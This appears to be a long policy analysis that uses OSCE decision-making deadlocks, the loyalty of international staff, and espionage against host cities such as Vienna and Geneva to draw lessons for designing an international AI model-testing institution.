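### One objection is enough

Under the OSCE's consensus rule, the chair drafts a text, delegates negotiate it, and the chair then asks the council whether any state objects. If one state objects, the decision fails, even if the other 56 want it.

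The chair can also circulate a text with a deadline, and the text passes unless a state objects in time. Ministers used this "silence procedure" in September 2025 to close the Minsk Process, the OSCE's long effort to settle the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh (OSCE, 2025). A state that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can attach a statement of how it interprets the decision. Britain and Spain did this on 19 March 2026, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 1558th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2026).

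How much damage an objection does depends on what happens when the members decide nothing:

| Decision | Result if one state objects |
|---|---|
| Extending a field mission | The mandate runs out and the mission closes |
| Annual budget | The last agreed budget continues in monthly instalments |
| Next chair | Nobody takes over when the current term ends |
| Senior appointment | The post falls vacant and a deputy or other official fills in |

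### The monitors leave Ukraine

From 2014, unarmed OSCE monitors watched the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine. Switzerland, which then chaired the OSCE, had led the talks that created their mission. The mission's mandate was due to expire on 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia objected to an extension, and a month later Poland, the chair that year, announced that the mission would close. Russia then ended the mandate of a second OSCE office in Ukraine, which ran reform projects, by objecting to its extension.

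The international monitors had already left, and they could have done little in a full-scale war. But the veto removed an organisation that could have returned quickly if the fighting had stopped.

Some local staff could not leave. In April 2022, Russian-backed forces in Donetsk and Luhansk detained Ukrainians who had worked for the mission. Courts under Russian control later sentenced Dmytro Shabanov and Maxim Petrov to 13 years in prison and Vadym Golda to 14. The OSCE's arrangements with Austria did not protect them in Luhansk, and the organisation has no founding treaty that obliges every member to respect its employees' immunity. An AI institution that hires local technicians outside its host country would need such a treaty, although a government at war might ignore it.

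### Four years on the 2021 budget

While its members disagreed about money, the OSCE was funded through "provisional twelfths". Each month it could spend about €11.5 million, a twelfth of its 2021 budget of €138.2 million. This paid salaries but bought less each year as prices rose. The monthly budgets also made long-term planning difficult, according to *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026), a policy brief for the Stimson Center in Washington.

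Russia blocked the budget, objecting mainly to the work of the OSCE's human rights office, which also observes elections. Armenia and Azerbaijan also blocked it, using their vetoes in disputes over Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*.

The United States then made its own demands at the ministers' meeting in Vienna in December 2025, calling for cuts of more than 10% and hinting that it might leave. It wanted the OSCE to "revert to its core functions" and criticised some of its election monitoring, according to The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026). The meeting ended with no budget and no chair for 2027, according to Liechtenstein (2025), *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*.

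Switzerland took the chair in January 2026 and secured agreement on a budget on 19 March. At €123.1 million, it was 10.9% below the 2021 figure before allowing for inflation, and more than 100 of about 2,000 staff had to leave. On 27 November the members agreed on €123.2 million for 2027. Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyansky, said Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had taken its comments into account, and that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at its 2026 level, according to Mamrov's *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро* (2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti.

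The Swiss deserve some credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the Nagorno-Karabakh dispute was no longer an obstacle and the American threat to leave gave everyone a reason to settle. Swiss neutrality probably wasn't decisive, at least for Russia. Earlier in November, Polyansky had complained that Switzerland, although it kept up a normal dialogue with Moscow, mostly took positions close to the EU's on questions of principle.

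### Estonia, Malta and the empty posts

Estonia wanted to chair the OSCE in 2024, but Russia blocked it. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, said this had been obvious even before the invasion. Diplomats considered keeping North Macedonia in the chair for a second year, but Russia seemed open to a country outside NATO, according to a report carried by the North Macedonian news agency MIA. Weeks before the term began, ministers settled on Malta, an EU member whose constitution commits it to neutrality.

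Malta's neutrality as chair helped here, rather than Austria's as host. A chair sets the agenda and drafts compromises, so a rival has much more reason to worry about who holds that post than about where the organisation is based.

The same ministers could agree only to extend the terms of the four most senior officials by nine months. Those terms ran out in September 2024, and the posts stayed vacant until ministers filled all four together that December. Filling the posts together makes agreement easier because each group of countries can get somebody it likes, but it also lets a dispute over one candidate hold up the other three. The war made the OSCE's paralysis much worse, but the consensus rule was already causing trouble. All four posts had also fallen vacant in 2020, after Azerbaijan and Tajikistan objected to one of the incumbents and other countries withdrew their support for the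 rest.

### Lugano, December 2026

Six countries offered to succeed Switzerland: Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway (Teige, 2026, *Norway Is in the Running to Lead the OSCE*). A year earlier, Cyprus's foreign minister had said that one member state was blocking his country's bid (Politis, 2025, *Cyprus’ OSCE Chairmanship Bid for 2027 Remains on the Table*). He didn't name the state, but it was probably Turkey, which does not recognise his government. The EU reportedly did not support Georgia (APA, 2026, *Media*). By late November Azerbaijan was emerging as a possible compromise, according to Euronews' *OSCE set to elect its presidency amid war and mistrust* (2026).

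Switzerland proposed choosing the chairs for 2027, 2028 and 2029 together and said that a large majority of members agreed, but that wasn't enough to pass the proposal. The ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December, which the American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend, ended without a decision. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss official who closed it, warned that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, committee meetings, decisions or special representatives, according to Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). The talks were due to move to Vienna the following week (Ziegler, 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*).

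The members agreed on the 2027 budget earlier than on any other in 20 years, as Fasel pointed out in Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026), but they might still have nobody to call a meeting in January.

### What kept working

The most useful exception to the consensus rule is the Moscow Mechanism, which member states agreed on in 1991. It lets them send up to three independent experts to investigate human rights problems. A state can invite the experts itself. A state that sees a particularly serious threat to human rights in another can also start an investigation with the support of nine more, even without the accused government's consent.

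In March 2022, 45 states used the mechanism with Ukraine's support. The next month, the experts reported clear patterns of Russian forces violating the laws of war. Later investigations covered the deportation of Ukrainian children and the detention of civilians. In July 2022, 38 states started an investigation into repression inside Russia, using the route that did not require Russia's consent. Russia refused to cooperate, so the rapporteur, the German lawyer Angelika Nussberger, had to work from outside the country.

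The mechanism can therefore produce a careful public report, but it can't force anyone to let investigators in. This limit matters a lot for AI, because investigators could learn much about an accident involving a model from the victims and from traces on other people's computers, but very little about how the developer had trained the model.

The OSCE also kept working in Ukraine through a support programme that its secretariat started in November 2022. Voluntary contributions from governments paid for projects such as clearing mines. Russia disputed the programme's legitimacy but could not veto it, because it used no money from the common budget and was not a field mission that needed a mandate.

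Kantaria recommends more voluntary funding, provided that donors don't restrict it to their own preferences. That would be ideal, but donors gave money for Ukraine largely because they wanted to help Ukraine. If the United States paid for an AI institution's tests in this way, China could reasonably suspect that the tests were an American programme with an international label.

Both arrangements worked because someone already had the authority to act. Russia could not block the Moscow Mechanism in 2022 because the Soviet Union had accepted it in 1991, when relations with the West were unusually good. The members could hardly have agreed on it after the invasion.

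### Consensus minus one

The OSCE's predecessor also adopted a way to act against a member without its consent. In January 1992 ministers agreed in Prague that the other members could take political steps against a state in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments, but only outside that state's territory. In July 1992 the members used this "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia returned in 2000.

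The rule would remove only Russia's own veto, so the other 56 states would all have to agree to suspend it, including Belarus, which let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory. No state was willing to protect Yugoslavia by blocking its suspension, and even Russia went along with it.

Many Western governments also preferred to keep Russia in the OSCE. Kantaria advises against suspending members because suspensions would damage the OSCE as a place for dialogue. An AI institution with the same rule would have the same problem, since the United States and China each have at least one friendly state that would object to their suspension.

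### Are rivals in the room worth the trouble?

Supporters of the OSCE point out that it is one of the few organisations in which Russia still sits with Ukraine and its Western allies. In 2023 some argued that it could again become a channel to Moscow when the time came to negotiate over Ukraine. That time has come, but the negotiators have mostly met outside the OSCE, in Istanbul, the Gulf and Geneva.

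The OSCE's practical experience is a better argument for it. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said it could help monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine, and few other organisations have eight years' experience of doing that there. But a new mission would need every participating state's consent to begin and, if it had a similar mandate, to continue, so Russia could close it again.

Critics think Russia's membership mainly gives it a way to obstruct the OSCE. In December 2022 Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said the OSCE was on a "highway to hell" because Russia abused its rules. Ukraine and the Baltic states boycotted the 2023 ministers' meeting because Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was coming. Lavrov in turn accused the West in 2024 of failing to respect consensus, according to SHR Monitor.

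The OSCE is probably worth keeping. It costs about as much a year as one or two modern fighter jets, it still observes elections, and a ceasefire could make it valuable again. An AI testing body could not wait as long, because after four years without a new budget its chips would be old and its tests nearly useless.

### What an AI body should decide without unanimity

The OSCE's troubles suggest that at least these decisions should not depend on every member's consent:

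- **Budget:** if members can't agree, last year's budget continues, with an automatic increase for prices and replacement chips.
- **Existing work:** a programme runs until members agree to end it, so a veto can't close it.
- **Chair:** the founding agreement fixes an order of rotation, and the next willing country takes over.
- **Senior staff:** officials stay until their successors arrive, and a large majority can choose a successor after a long deadlock.
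- **Meetings:** the head of the secretariat, or any few members, can call one.
- **Accident investigations:** a small group of members can send experts and publish what they find.
- **Test updates:** technical staff replace tests that have leaked or become too easy.
- **Voluntary money:** the secretariat can accept it for purposes that members approved in advance.

Access to a country's unreleased models would still need that country's consent, since neither the United States nor China would join otherwise.

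Most of these rules set what happens when members fail to agree, and rivals should find that easier to accept than majority voting. If a large majority can choose the director, one rival's friends may impose a director on the other, much as the United States did at the atomic agency in 1957. Automatic continuation also has a drawback, because a member happy with last year's budget has little reason to negotiate a new one. But its refusal to negotiate would only delay changes, and the evaluators could keep testing.

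## Can staff from rival states serve the institution rather than their governments?

An AI testing body could have sensible voting rules and still fail because the United States or China doesn't trust its staff. Many of its evaluators would have to come from those two countries, because most of the people who know how to test the strongest models are there. The evaluators would have relatives at home and would probably hope to work there again, and both governments would be eager to know what they had learned.

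### A rule about orders

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government" and forbids governments to try to influence them. Staff may keep their opinions and their affection for their country, because the article restricts only who may tell them what to do.

The idea that international staff should serve the institution rather than their governments was fairly new. Before the First World War, governments lent officials to international offices temporarily. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961) recounts that an early plan for the League of Nations would have given it nine national secretaries, each with staff from one country. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, instead hired people who would answer only to the League. In 1945 China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States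 jointly proposed article 100 of the UN Charter, and the other founding members accepted it unanimously.

A government can evade the rule that staff serve only the institution by giving its citizens orders or by controlling which of them are hired. At a UN preparatory meeting in London, one delegate proposed that governments approve the appointment of their own citizens so that governments would have confidence in the staff. Most countries rejected the proposal because it would have given governments influence over the Secretary-General. The United States, the UN's host and largest contributor, soon began vetting its citizens anyway.

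### American loyalty checks

In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury investigated Americans on the UN staff for links to communism. The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed several who had refused to answer questions and let FBI agents fingerprint American staff inside the UN building. In January 1953, *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953) set up procedures for giving the Secretary-General information about American staff and applicants. Troutman, a federal judge, explained in a 1986 case about the order that a loyalty board evaluated them all and issued advisory opinions.

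The State Department's *Circular airgram* of 1953 justified this by pointing to a commission of jurists that Lie had consulted. The department welcomed the commission's report as an impartial statement that he could and should remove Americans who engaged in subversive activities against the United States.

The UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard employment disputes, ordered compensation in eleven dismissal cases, but some governments did not want to pay. The International Court of Justice's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) gives the total as $179,420. The court advised by nine votes to three that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to pay, and the Assembly paid. Most of the dismissed staff received money rather than their jobs back, so the ruling mainly benefited future officials.

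Hammarskjöld, who succeeded Lie in 1953, accepted information from governments but made the final decision himself. He argued that if he dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence he was not allowed to see, he would in effect be taking instructions. By his account, the United States came to recognise this principle in its procedures. An AI testing body would find the principle hard to follow, because the evidence against a suspected evaluator would usually come from an intelligence agency that didn't want to share it.

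### "No neutral men"

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought no official could be impartial. In the spring of 1961, the American journalist Walter Lippmann reported him as saying that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Khrushchev had already proposed in September 1960, when he was angry about the UN's operation in the Congo, to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the West, the Soviet bloc and the non-aligned countries. All three would have had to agree before acting, so each side could have vetoed the UN's daily work.

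In a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, Hammarskjöld granted that officials have sympathies and ideals, but said they have a duty to notice these and keep them from influencing what they do, as every judge does. This is a good answer for officials who decide things openly, since others can examine their reasons. It is less reassuring about secrets, because an evaluator who tells an old colleague about a rival's model over dinner leaves no reasoning for others to examine.

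Khrushchev's three-headed secretariat never happened. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September, Moscow accepted a single successor, U Thant of Burma. But the Soviet Union kept control of its own citizens at the UN by a simpler method: it sent nearly all of them on secondment, lending them for a fixed term and expecting them back.

### Vladimir Yakimetz asks to stay

The International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987) describes one secondment. Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN in 1977 on a five-year contract to revise Russian translations and later moved to a planning office. The UN then extended his contract to 26 December 1983.

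On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's superior told him that he intended to request another extension of his contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he told the Soviet mission he was resigning from his government posts. In November the UN told him it would not extend his contract. A General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years of good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a career post, and Yakimetz argued that he had not received it.

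An aide to the Secretary-General told The New York Times that extending Yakimetz's contract had required Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused. The UN later conceded that there was no legal bar to giving him a career post but maintained that it had considered him properly. The Administrative Tribunal rejected his claim. In 1987 the International Court of Justice found by 11 votes to 3 that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, the American judge treated the main issue as whether the UN had really given Yakimetz proper consideration.

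The UN probably didn't take an order from Moscow in the sense of Article 100. But any other Soviet official could see that breaking with the government was likely to mean losing the UN job too. When a government controls its citizens' next job, it can influence them while rarely sending instructions.

Soviet officials seconded to the UN were not always loyal to Moscow either. Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior of them, passed information to the CIA before he defected in 1978.

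### Interpol loses its president

Career staff are exposed to pressure from their governments too, because they go home. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, the international police organisation based in Lyon, flew to China and disappeared. His wife reported him missing. On 7 October Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received and accepted his resignation the same day. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery, in a case his wife says was political.

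Meng's case is unusual because Interpol's presidency is a part-time role chairing its executive committee, and he had remained a vice-minister of public security in Beijing. He may also have taken the bribes. Still, the speed of his resignation shows how little an organisation can do once the home government is holding its official. International organisations commonly pay for their staff to go home on leave, so Chinese and American evaluators in Geneva would be within reach of their own governments every year or two, although the Americans would have much better protection from their courts.

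### Do officials favour their own countries?

International officials often seem to favor their home countries, especially when they control valuable resources and have wide discretion over them. In the European Union, the agriculture commissioner controls a very large fund. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, found that providing this commissioner raises a country's share of the total EU budget by one percentage point on average, worth €850 million a year. Governments nominate commissioners, so this is better evidence about political appointees than about staff.

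International judges also swear to be impartial. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong statistical evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them, and also states about as rich as their own. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the court's divided votes up to January 2023 and found that judges split along much the same lines as their governments do in the General Assembly. The Yakimetz vote roughly fits this pattern, since the Soviet and Chinese judges were in the majority and the three dissenters were American, British and Norwegian, though the Italian and Japanese judges sided with the majority. Judges may share their compatriots' view of the world, which would produce the same pattern without instructions from their governments.

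The best evidence on ordinary staff comes from the World Bank. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2022) used more than 50,000 contracts from 1,729 development projects to compare how the same project leaders behaved at home and abroad. Local companies won about 80% of all contracts. They were 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win when the project leader was working in his or her home country. The gap shrank to about six points after Heinzel allowed for differences between countries in each year.

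This may not be favouritism, although it looks like it. If leaders were improperly helping their compatriots, they would probably award more contracts without open competition. Such contracts were 7 to 8 points less common under leaders working at home, or about equally common in the strictest comparison. Heinzel concludes that these leaders mostly used local knowledge to find good suppliers, as the Bank wanted. I am a little less sure, because this measure would miss a quiet favour within an open competition.

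Evaluators have little room to favour anyone when they run a fixed set of questions and count the answers, but they have a great deal when they decide which dangers to look for or when to stop trying to break a model's safeguards. None of these studies measured whether officials pass secrets to their home governments. Such leaks would probably worry the two governments more than a biased score.

### Russians after 2022

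Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested whether international organisations would keep staff from a country that many of their members now treated as an enemy. There seems to be no full count of the Russians who stayed, but they included several prominent officials. Tatiana Valovaya continued to run the UN's Geneva office, and Mikhail Chudakov remained a deputy head of the IAEA in Vienna.

Other institutions had more difficulty after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within a week, the United States moved to expel a Russian member of the UN staff in New York, whom it called an intelligence operative. When the IAEA sent a team to the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia that summer, the team reportedly included no Americans or Britons. CERN ended its agreements with Russian institutes in November 2024. Several hundred scientists lost access, but Russians employed by institutes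 elsewhere could continue their work there.

Who employed staff and what they were assigned to do seem to have mattered more than their nationality. Russians could keep working at an organisation, but managers avoided sending staff from either side on assignments where their nationality could cause trouble. An AI testing body could hardly do this, because nationality would matter most in its most important assignments.

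### What an evaluator takes home

Suppose an American evaluator testing a Chinese model discovers that a certain kind of request gets it to help with cyberattacks. The evaluator could easily remember this weakness without copying files or breaking into anything, and American intelligence agencies could use it against every company that relies on the model. A Chinese evaluator who tested an American model would be equally valuable to Beijing.

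China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 makes the second case look worse to Americans. Article 7 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and assist national intelligence work in accordance with the law. It doesn't specify how this applies to a citizen employed by an international body, and the Chinese government denies that it obliges anyone to spy abroad. The law may not matter much, since a government that can put pressure on an evaluator's parents doesn't need a statute. A treaty promise not to use the law would also be impossible to check.

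The United States has no equally broad duty, but many of its best evaluators would hold security clearances, which generally go only to citizens. Holders must protect secrets for life and report close, continuing contacts with foreigners, which could make an office friendship with a Chinese colleague awkward. Tests for biological or cyber weapons may also draw on classified information, and then only cleared people can write them. The US government could remove an evaluator from this work by withdrawing the clearance without telling the institution why, which would be quite close to the loyalty checks of 1953.

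AI companies would compete with the institution for staff. A senior specialist at a UN agency in Geneva earns very roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year after tax, while Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Ordinary evaluators won't get such offers, but they could easily double or triple their pay by moving to a company. A company that hires one also gets someone who has seen how its competitors' models fail.

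### Four remedies and their costs

A country under IAEA inspection can refuse any inspector the agency proposes. This keeps out suspected spies without requiring proof, but it also lets a country remove inspectors for being too effective. In September 2023 Iran barred several, and the agency's head said this had effectively removed about a third of the most experienced group assigned there. An AI testing body could let each member refuse a few testers a year without giving reasons, and require evidence for any further refusals. Even a few refusals could weaken the testing, since probably few people in the world can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

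Another approach is to pair evaluators from the two rivals. Argentina and Brazil do something similar in their joint nuclear agency, which sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. Each evaluator can catch the other's biased scoring, and if they disagree, the institution can report both assessments. But pairing roughly doubles the staff needed, and it doesn't stop leaks, since it guarantees that someone from the rival country sees the results.

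Career contracts would loosen the home government's control over an evaluator's next job. The UN made a similar change after its weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, which relied mostly on experts lent by governments. Reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq, confirming part of Iraq's allegations. The Security Council then created a new inspection body whose staff worked for the UN under article 100 of the UN Charter. Critics complained that the change lost experienced people.

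Hammarskjöld thought that a secretariat could use some officials lent by governments but would come under serious strain if short-term staff made up more than about a third of the total. Permanent jobs are a problem in AI because someone who left a leading laboratory five years ago may no longer know how its models work. A single seven-year contract that no government had the right to end or renew might be a reasonable compromise. The institution would have to pay much more than the UN does, and even then governments could put pressure on staff through their families at home.

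Limiting what each person sees is the most useful protection against leaks. One group could write the tests without knowing which model they were for. The model's owner could run the tests on it under observation, and a small group from third countries could read the full answers. Evaluators from the rival state would receive only an agreed summary of, for example, whether the model gave dangerous help and how serious it was. An AI system could do much of the reading and have its memory wiped afterwards, if the rivals could agree on whose AI to use.

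Showing evaluators only fragments considerably lowers the quality of their work. Skilled evaluators find weaknesses by reading an answer and changing the next question, which they can't do well from fragments. To rely on the summary, each government must also trust the third-country readers, whom both rivals would try to recruit.

The limits should therefore depend on the test. Staff from rival states can work openly in pairs on whether a model follows instructions or admits its mistakes, where a leak would do little harm. For tests involving weapons and cyberattacks, the institution should let the rivals' evaluators help design the tests but keep the models' full answers with career staff from third countries. Anyone who reads those answers should agree not to work for an AI company or an intelligence agency for a year or two after leaving, and should receive full pay during that time. The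 institution could enforce this ban against companies by withholding the pay and refusing to test the models of any company that broke it, but it would have no good way to enforce it against an intelligence agency.

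## Can a neutral capital protect sensitive AI models from spies?

Even if no evaluator leaked anything, an intelligence agency that wanted a model's weights could try to break into the facility's computers, bug its offices or bribe a technician. It would probably already have officers in Vienna or Geneva.

### Why spies like Vienna

Spies often pose as diplomats, because a host can expel a diplomat but normally can't prosecute one. A city full of international organisations has more diplomatic posts for spies to use than an ordinary capital. Russia has an embassy in Vienna, a mission to the UN bodies there and another to the OSCE, and Austria has expelled people from all three in recent years, according to The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna’s ‘den of spies’ image* (2026). The other countries' delegations also give spies plenty of targets.

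In May 2026, Austria expelled three Russian diplomats over satellite spying, according to Kronen Zeitung's *Russen in Wien bei Satellitenspionage ertappt* (2026). Vindobona's *Espionage Alert in Vienna* (2026) reports that the defence ministry warned its soldiers in August about 21 suspected Russian agents. Murdoch's *Austria expels Russian Embassy and OSCE diplomats over suspected spying* (2026) reports that Austria expelled four more diplomats in October, three from the embassy and one from the OSCE delegation, bringing the total since 2020 to 18.

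Austria also tries to keep spies out, and has refused visas to diplomats in 63 cases since March 2025, according to ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026). This is sensible, but awkward for a country that promises to admit delegates. Governments rarely want to publish their evidence for suspecting a visitor of spying, so outsiders can't easily tell a security refusal from a political one.

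### A law that protects Austria

Section 256 of Austria's criminal code applies to anyone who "sets up or operates a secret intelligence service to the detriment of" Austria, or who supports one in any way. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, according to JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*. Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, held in *RS OGH 1982/10/14 12Os118/82* (1982) that the information need not be a state secret, but passing it on must harm concrete and vital Austrian interests. Section 319 bans running a military intelligence service in Austria for a foreign power and carries a maximum sentence of two years (JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*).

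A motion in the Austrian Parliament traced section 256 to 1956 and called it a legacy of the Allied occupation. Under this law, a Chinese agent who copied an American model from a testing facility in Vienna could argue that Austria had lost nothing. Prosecutors might reply that Austria's standing as a host is a vital interest, or charge the agent under ordinary hacking and theft laws instead.

On 11 November 2026 the government presented a bill to change this. It would raise the maximum sentence for spying against Austria to ten years and make spying on the EU or an international organisation a crime punishable by up to five years. It would also ban recruiting agents. The bill still has to go through a several-week review and then parliament. The previous government announced a similar plan in 2024 but did not agree on a law before that year's election.

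The new offence would apparently not cover spying on other states or foreign companies. An AI facility would therefore benefit from Austria recognising it by name as an international organisation, especially if it was based on a joint declaration and had no founding treaty.

### The raid on Austria's own service

A better law won't help much if the people who enforce it are compromised. On 28 February 2018, police from a unit that normally dealt with street crime raided Austria's domestic intelligence agency, the BVT, and took away large amounts of data. Prosecutors were investigating allegations of misconduct made in an anonymous dossier. The interior minister at the time, Herbert Kickl, belonged to the far-right Freedom Party, which had a cooperation agreement with Vladimir Putin's party. A court later ruled most of the searches unlawful, but by then foreign agencies had begun to share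 less intelligence with Austria. In December 2021, Austria replaced the BVT with a new directorate.

On 20 May 2026 a Vienna court convicted Egisto Ott, who had worked for the BVT, of spying for Russia and of offences including misuse of office and bribery. It sentenced him to four years and one month in prison. The court found that he had searched police databases for people Moscow wanted to find, according to Murphy (2026), in *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds*. He had also supplied, for €20,000, a laptop with hardware that EU governments use for secure communications. Ott says he is innocent. He has appealed, and prosecutors have appealed against the length of the sentence, according to News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026).

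In July prosecutors charged Ott again, this time with his former superior Martin Weiss. According to Lindorfer (2026), in *Causa BVT*, they say the two were behind a 26-page dossier that named interior ministry staff and set off the 2018 raid. If the prosecutors are right, Ott, who has since been convicted of spying for Russia, helped wreck his own agency's relations with its partners.

A small country can't track every foreign spy alone, so it depends heavily on intelligence from partner countries. This is a problem for a neutral host of an AI facility, because the best tips about Chinese spies would probably come from the United States or its allies, which would be very unlikely to send tips about their own spies.

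### Russians and Chinese in Geneva

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (2025) says Russia and China pose the greatest espionage threat and keep undercover officers at their diplomatic missions. It lists international organisations and research institutes among their targets, and expects Geneva to remain a "hotspot for illegal intelligence". In its 2026 report, the service put the number of suspected Russian intelligence officers in the country in the dozens, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss security situation is worsening, says intelligence chief*.

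Christian Dussey, then chief of Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service, said in 2023 that at least a third of about 220 accredited Russian staff in Geneva and Bern probably worked for intelligence agencies, ThePrint reported. The service's report *Switzerland's Security 2023* partly attributed the Russian intelligence presence to the country's role as a host.

Chinese agents also pose as scientists, journalists and entrepreneurs, according to International Business Times' *Switzerland Swarming With Russian Spies?*. Such agents would be harder for an AI institution to deal with, because it would need to invite Chinese scientists, and nearly all of them would be genuine.

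Swiss law reaches slightly further than Austria's. Anyone who carries out military spying on Swiss soil for one foreign state against another faces up to three years in prison, according to droit-bilingue.ch's *Art. 301 Nachrichtendienst gegen fremde Staaten*. It is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model counts as a military matter. Another article, on passing trade secrets to foreign governments, might fit a company's model weights better. The Swiss government wants to give its intelligence service stronger legal powers against espionage, according to SEPOS's consultation draft, *The Security Policy Strategy of Switzerland 2026*.

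In 2025 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that sensitive information had gone from the Swiss intelligence service's cyber unit to Kaspersky, a Russian security company. An official inquiry largely cleared the unit in September 2026 but left some uncertainty about Kaspersky, according to Bulleri's *Nachrichtendienst durch Untersuchung entlastet* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence service 'largely' plugged data leak holes* (2026) reports that the service has carried out most of the inquiry's recommendations.

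Western agencies work in these cities too. Edward Snowden, who later leaked American secrets, worked for the CIA in Geneva under diplomatic cover from 2007. In 2018 Austrian newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had spied for years on some 2,000 targets in Austria, including the IAEA and the OSCE. Everyone Austria has recently expelled was Russian, which Beijing would presumably notice.

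### Crypto AG

Crypto AG would give Beijing a better reason for suspicion. The company, based in the Swiss canton of Zug, made cipher machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies and armies. Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, moved the business to Switzerland in the early 1950s. He had an understanding with American intelligence about which countries would get his best machines.

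In June 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, hiding their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein. American and German specialists then influenced the design of its machines so that their agencies could read many customers' messages. Most employees didn't know. More than 120 countries bought the equipment over the decades, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. American intelligence read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis and gave Britain information from Argentine messages during the Falklands war.

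The scheme nearly collapsed in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the owners. Iran held him for nine months and released him after the company paid about $1 million. The Germans, worried about exposure, sold their share to the CIA the following year. The CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post, SRF and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in February 2020.

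That November, an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The Swiss service later worked with the Americans and used the machines to collect its own intelligence. The committee thought this cooperation was legal, but criticised the service's chiefs for keeping it from the ministers they answered to. The government as a whole learned about it only in late 2019.

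Swiss neutrality was part of the sales pitch. A government that would never have bought a cipher machine from the CIA could feel safe buying one from a company in Zug, so neutrality served as cover for one side. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, apparently because they suspected, correctly, that the company had Western ties.

Iran, one of the main victims, still sends messages to Washington through the Swiss, which suggests that the scandal did limited damage to Switzerland as a messenger. But Iran wants the Americans to read those messages, and a Chinese laboratory would want to keep its model weights secret from them. The laboratory should want to inspect the locks, network equipment and chips itself, whoever the supplier claims to be.

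### The Hague, April 2018

The Netherlands is a NATO member and hosts the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose members include Russia. In April 2018 the OPCW was examining the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England, and investigating a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

Four Russian military intelligence officers arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports, rented a car and parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for hacking into the organisation's network. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped them on 13 April and put them on a flight to Moscow the same day. The Dutch government published the details in October.

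The team had planned to go on to Switzerland. The Dutch believed its target there was a laboratory in Spiez that analysed samples for the OPCW. American prosecutors say that some of the same officers had hacked an anti-doping official's laptop in Lausanne two years earlier.

The comparison makes the Dutch look good, but it rests on one success, and the public rarely hears about undetected operations. In 2023 the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, suffered a cyberattack that it attributed to espionage. A NATO host also has strong reasons to catch Russian spies. The OPCW case doesn't show whether such a host would stop an American team outside a building full of Chinese models.

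### Singapore

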